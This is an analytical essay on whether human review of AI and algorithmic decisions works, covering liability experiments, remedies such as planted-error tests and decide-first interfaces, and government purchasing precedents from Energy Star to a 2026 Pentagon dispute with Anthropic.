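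In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight that the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and avoid responsibility for it. On this view, a law that rewards human review without testing whether it works could lead to more use of bad software than a law that never mentioned review.

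### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little real control. After Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, for example, prosecutors charged the employee at the wheel but not the company.

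Social workers who use software to assess risks to children can be blamed whether they override it or follow it, as Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. They can be accused of ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, or of enforcing a bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Such a reviewer is valuable to a developer even if they catch no errors, because they may take on part of the liability. That gives developers an incentive to build advisory products, but not to help the reviewer decide well.

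Experiments with mock jurors suggest that liability can push reviewers toward agreeing with the machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in what an AI had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI found | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
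|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI detected it | 73% | 79% |

Participants sided against radiologists who overrode a correct alert much more often than against those who had no AI. They were little or no more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. Radiologists could reduce their risk by following up every alert, including ones that look false. Patients would then have unnecessary scans, but these seldom lead to lawsuits. When participants in the brain bleed case also learned how often the AI's alerts were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49%.

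In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) also found an incentive to agree with AI advice, but only when the advice was standard. They gave about 2,000 US adults stories in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting its advice gave doctors no similar advantage. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, so the size of these effects may differ in a courtroom. But believing that jurors think this way is enough to affect how doctors review AI advice.

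### Making the review real

One remedy is to specify the reviewer's working conditions. The ICO's draft guidance covers authority, training and timing, and a legislature could add a minimum time for each review. Time and authority are probably necessary, since nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but there is less evidence that they are enough. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were trained and free to disagree with the AI, yet its wrong suggestions still made them less accurate.

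Regulators could also look at how often reviewers override the software. This can expose people who aren't really reviewing, such as someone who never overrides a tool that is wrong one time in ten. But the measure becomes useless when errors are rare. If one agent command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a careless one approves 100%. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and the law requires reviewers to reject 5% of its output, at least four in five of their rejections will be mistakes.

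Planting errors tests the reviewer more directly. Airport X-ray systems already insert images of fake weapons among real bags to see whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same test for people who review AI agents, with a break or retraining for those who miss too many. Suppose a company slips 50 fraudulent invoices into a clerk's queue over a year, and the clerk catches 40. The clerk's true catch rate is then probably between about 69% and 91%. At $2.50 per check, the test costs $125 in wages. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and Wolfe's results suggest this could help the clerk catch real ones.

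Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use data from this kind of monitoring to judge workers for other purposes, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well. A clerk might learn to recognize the planted invoices, for example. The test is also harder to design for work such as hiring, where experts may disagree about which decisions are errors.

Another remedy is to have the person decide before seeing the machine's answer. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed its bad advice less often when the interface forced them to think, for example by making them choose before they saw the suggestion. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants liked these interfaces less. A developer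 that added such a step voluntarily could therefore lose customers to one that didn't, which is an argument for requiring it by law.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether the timing of AI advice mattered to 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first seems to make people more independent of the AI, which helps only if their own judgment is good enough.

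Jurors seem to favor radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible. That fell to about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. If courts respond the same way, hospitals would have a reason to buy software that hides its result until the radiologist has read the scan.

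The drawback is cost, because a recruiter who has to judge all 10,000 applications before seeing a score saves no time by using the software, and the employer would pay for the software on top of £10,000 for recruiters. A law could limit the requirement to decisions where a mistake is serious and the person is known to be good at the task. For other decisions, it could require proof that review works before a product is treated as advisory. Green proposes a similar rule for governments, which would have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. Under such a law, a developer that wanted lighter liability for its invoice software would have to show that clerks using its approval screen caught, say, half of the planted frauds. If the clerks performed like Anthropic's testers, they would fail, and the developer would have to improve the screen or accept the liability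 of an autonomous product.

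## Government purchasing as a lever on design

Without changing liability law, a government can require proof that human review works as a condition of its own contracts. An agency buying invoice software could insist that a clerk approve every payment, or that clerks catch half the frauds planted in a trial. The supplier would decide whether to build a version that meets the condition for the agency alone, sell that version to everyone, or give up the contract.

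### One version or two

Suppose an invoice software company has 10,000 customers, including 1,000 public agencies, and earns $600 a year from each. A separate government version would cost $200,000 a year to maintain. The agencies might ask for a log of every payment, which costs $1 per customer, or for mandatory approval of every payment. In the earlier example, an advisory invoice system earned its developer $20 less per customer each month, so requiring approval for private customers too would cost the company $240 a year for each of them.

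| What the agencies require | Cost of giving it to all 9,000 private customers | Cost of a separate government version | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment log | $9,000 | $200,000 | Gives everyone the log |
| Approval of every payment | $2.16 million | $200,000 | Makes two versions |
| Approval, available as a setting | $2.16 million | Almost nothing | Turns the setting on for agencies |

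The company would put mandatory approval in every customer's product only if agencies made up more than about 92% of its customers. Even if it could make only one version, it would earn more by giving up the agencies unless they made up more than about 29% of its customers.

A public buyer's requirements change the product sold to everyone when the buyer accounts for a large share of demand, the required feature is cheap to add, and a separate version for that buyer would be expensive. The last condition is unlikely to hold for approval steps in software, because an agency can often get them by changing a setting, as with Claude Code's auto mode.

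### Computers that go to sleep

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that used 30 watts or less when idle, about 70% less than in normal use. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992) described cost-effective improvements that manufacturers could already make, and laptops were beginning to include similar features to save battery power. Manufacturers still saw little demand. ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) recounts that one major company considered adding low-power modes to its main products, but its marketing department advised against it.

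In April 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star standard, starting within 180 days. The order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), describes the federal government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. Agencies could make exceptions for reasons such as cost or availability. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified, and all the major manufacturers were taking part.

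The EPA runs the program and has an interest in reporting success. Some of the growth might have happened without the order, since manufacturers could already sign up voluntarily. But the timing and the economics are persuasive evidence that the order contributed. The government was the largest buyer but may not have bought most of the computers. Even so, the feature cost so little that a manufacturer had no reason to keep a second range without it.

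The order also required suppliers to ship machines with the low-power mode switched on, because office workers rarely changed such settings. Defaults matter for AI too, as Claude Code's permission settings showed. But an approval step takes up a clerk's time on every invoice, while a sleeping monitor only makes its user wait a moment. A private customer therefore has much more reason to switch off the approval step than the low-power mode.

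### Five thousand Fords

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, wanted 5,000 model-year 1985 sedans with driver airbags. General Motors opposed the requirement, and only Ford bid. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the GSA later bought another 1,500 Ford Tempos with airbags, and the Defense Department bought 300. The second GSA contract cost $12 million, or $8,000 per car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

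The first order made up less than one in 2,000 of the new cars sold in the United States that year, far too few to make carmakers redesign all their cars. It was useful mostly as a demonstration. NHTSA counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in government and police fleets, and knew of none in which they had failed to work as designed. Ford also offered the airbag to commercial fleets, and several insurance companies bought Tempos to encourage its use.

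In 1988 Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six of its car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988). Regulation is a strong rival explanation to government purchasing. In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole had signed a rule requiring cars to have either driver airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989 (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). Carmakers would have had to install one or the other even if the GSA had bought Tempos without airbags.

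But the rule let carmakers choose, and many chose automatic belts at first. Evidence that airbags worked on the road could have influenced that choice, and it may have helped persuade Congress in 1991 to require airbags. The government's purchase probably sped up the adoption of airbags, which regulation then completed.

The GSA got airbags only because it was willing to pay for them. Automotive Fleet reported that only American Motors bid on an earlier purchase of 3,177 sedans, apparently because a legal limit of $1,500 per car left carmakers so little profit. A government that wanted AI products with effective human review would likewise have to pay more than it would for an agent.

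### Security that too few customers bought

The Defense Department's Orange Book graded the security of computer systems from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates its final form to 1983. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the change of strategy it was part of, in which the government moved from funding research to evaluating commercial products. Under the new strategy, companies would pay to build secure systems, and the government's ratings would help them find buyers.

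An A1 rating required a formal mathematical model of a system's security and a proof that the system's top-level design followed the model. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest computer makers, spent much of the 1980s building a system to meet this standard. The system let customers with different security clearances share one machine without seeing each other's data. DEC canceled it in 1990, during trials at customers' sites, because the company expected too few sales. Export controls had also shrunk the foreign market.

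Agencies had encouraged companies to build such systems, but often bought ordinary ones that were cheaper and newer and ran more programs. Another system, LOCK, aimed to exceed the A1 requirements, but its developers deployed only a couple of dozen in military command centers, according to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*. Each copy was extremely expensive because so few buyers shared the cost of years of specialized engineering.

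The Orange Book did better at the less demanding C2 level, which required features such as individual logins and a record of who had opened which files. A 1987 federal policy called for C2 protection on many government systems by 1992, and Microsoft later got a version of Windows NT rated at that level. Businesses also wanted these features, so vendors could include them in the products they sold to everyone. AI purchasing could easily produce the same split, in which every product has cheap activity logs but almost none has carefully tested human review.

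### A language for one customer

The Defense Department created the programming language Ada in the 1970s because its contractors were writing software in hundreds of languages, which made the software expensive to maintain. From 1987 the department required Ada for new software, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). The department gave some projects waivers, and the council said in a statement in Software Engineering News that the policy had been applied unevenly.

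The Pentagon's requirement that contractors use the programming language Ada did affect the software it received. A 1995 survey found about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon systems, more than of any other language. But few programmers used Ada outside military and safety-critical work, while the commercial software market grew rapidly in other languages. A contractor could write a missile's software in Ada and its other products in C, since nobody else was buying the missile software. Commercial companies would have had to retrain programmers and replace their tools to use Ada, and they gained nothing from the Pentagon's approval.

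In 1997 the council recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software and dropping it elsewhere. But on April 29, Emmett Paige, an assistant secretary of defense, ended the requirement altogether (Hamilton and Pape, *Ada*, 2017). Ada is still used in aircraft and railway systems, where its strictness is worth the extra effort.

The Defense Department's Ada requirement failed to change the general software market, even though the department was a huge customer. It spent mostly on products that only it bought, so its large budget gave it little influence over what companies sold to each other.

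### What governments require of the AI they buy

Two memoranda that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 govern how civilian agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21, which covers use, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

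Human oversight doesn't exempt a system from the high-impact category. An agency would have to meet the requirements whether its software rejects benefit claims alone or an official approves each rejection, much as under the EU's AI Act. The phrase "principal basis" in the definition could still favor advisory designs, because software that supplies one of several factors in an official's decision may not qualify as high-impact. An agency could exploit this gap by understating the software's role. New York's hiring law has a similar gap.

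M-25-22, which covers purchases, tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, to protect government data and to write contracts that let them test high-impact systems. Agencies should also have suppliers notify them before adding new AI features, which could stop a routine update from giving an advisory product the ability to act. But neither memorandum sets a preference for advisory products, and both encourage agencies to adopt AI faster. An agency that wants to cut its processing costs has the same reasons to prefer agents as a private company does.

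Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government last revised substantially in June 2025, requires federal departments to score each system with a questionnaire that sorts it into one of four impact levels. Software can make the decision at levels I and II, where the effects are generally brief and reversible, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. A supplier therefore can't sell a federal department a fully autonomous system for decisions at those two higher levels.

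This targets human effort at the cases where a mistake matters most. However, a department that takes enough precautions gets a 15% reduction in its score. Level III starts just above 50%, so a project that scored 55% before the reduction would end up at level II, where the software could decide alone. This may be sensible if the precautions work, but it means that consultation and documentation can replace a human decision-maker.

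Canada's immigration department uses software that sorts visitor visa applications. The software can find applicants eligible in the simplest cases, but only an officer can refuse an application. Some US states similarly let insurers' software approve care but not deny it. Canada's rule can determine how such a system works in Canada without giving a software company any reason to change what it sells to banks.

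### Weapons that choose their targets

Since 2012, the US Defense Department has had a purchasing rule based directly on autonomy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous.

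Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials consider, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The exemption for supervised weapons covers only certain defensive uses against equipment, so a drone that hunts for soldiers would need approval even with an operator watching.

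The directive deals well with designs that can switch modes. A weapon loses the semi-autonomous exemption if its designers intended it to work autonomously in any mode, even if nobody plans to use that mode. Under the same rule, an invoice system would count as an agent if any setting let it pay without approval. The rule avoids arguments about how customers use a product, but it would also deny a discount to a company that kept approval switched on.

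The extra approval gives a program manager in a hurry some reason to leave target selection to an operator. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and the department still wants autonomous weapons. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Enemies can jam the link between a drone and its operator, so relying on human control can make a mission fail as well as slow it down. Avoiding a few months of review won't justify that risk for a weapon that the department considers essential.

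### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The Defense Department has used its purchasing power to push developers away from advisory designs. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demands, and the company argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

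The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Days before these measures began, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

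The courts have so far disagreed about the measures. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

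OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department soon after Trump's order. OpenAI says the contract prohibits using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, which would make them harder to build into a weapon. The department can't remove this technical limit just by reinterpreting the contract.

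The case shows that government purchasing does not necessarily favor human control. Officials can require suppliers to add an approval step or remove one, and a new administration can reverse its predecessor's terms without asking Congress. A supplier that expects such reversals will be reluctant to build its main product around either requirement.

The dispute also showed that the government has stronger leverage than a contract. *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) puts the canceled contract at $200 million, little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The order to military contractors threatened much larger private sales. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the court more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the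 company still warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

A government could also favor advisory designs through its contractors, for instance by requiring them to have a person approve AI-made changes to military software. That would reach many more buyers than the agencies themselves. But the August ruling suggests a limit. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the judge let the department choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic across unrelated business for refusing its terms.

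### How much AI the public sector buys

Anthropic's court filings show roughly how much of its revenue comes from the public sector. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that, before the blacklisting, the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, including over $150 million tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Anthropic had good reason to stress the size of the loss, so it is unlikely to have deliberately underestimated the figure.

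Anthropic's other sales grew rapidly in the meantime. Quartz reported that the company's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the months after the dispute began. If public customers had brought in $500 million, they would have accounted for at most about 1.7% of that. Nolan's figure of $17 billion for the third quarter is an annual rate of $68 billion, which would lower the share to about 0.7%.

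These percentages compare a forecast from early in the year with later sales, and public-sector revenue might have grown too if Trump hadn't banned Anthropic. The company had projected public-sector sales of several billion dollars a year within five years, but even $3 billion would be only 4.4% of its annualized third-quarter sales.

In the invoice example, a public share of 1% could change everyone's product only if the change cost less than about $6 per private customer a year. An activity log or a clearer approval screen that customers can switch off might meet that limit. Mandatory approval, at $240, would far exceed it. Purchasing rules are therefore likely to lead companies like Anthropic to build government versions rather than change the general product. Anthropic told the court that it had already developed Claude models to help the department protect national security.

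Some other companies depend much more on government customers. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and businesses, got about 55% of its 2024 revenue from governments. An approval requirement could shape its main product, especially if several governments adopted the same one. The same is probably true of companies that specialize in benefits administration, policing or border control. A wrong decision in these fields can do serious harm, so a purchasing rule could be useful there even if it had no effect on office software.

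For the general market, the airbag purchase is a better model than Energy Star. The GSA could buy invoice software with several kinds of approval screen, plant false invoices in each agency's queue, and publish how many the clerks caught and how much the checking cost. A few thousand clerks are too small a market to make any developer redesign its product, but insurers could use the results to set premiums, and courts could use them to decide whether a careful company would have included the check.
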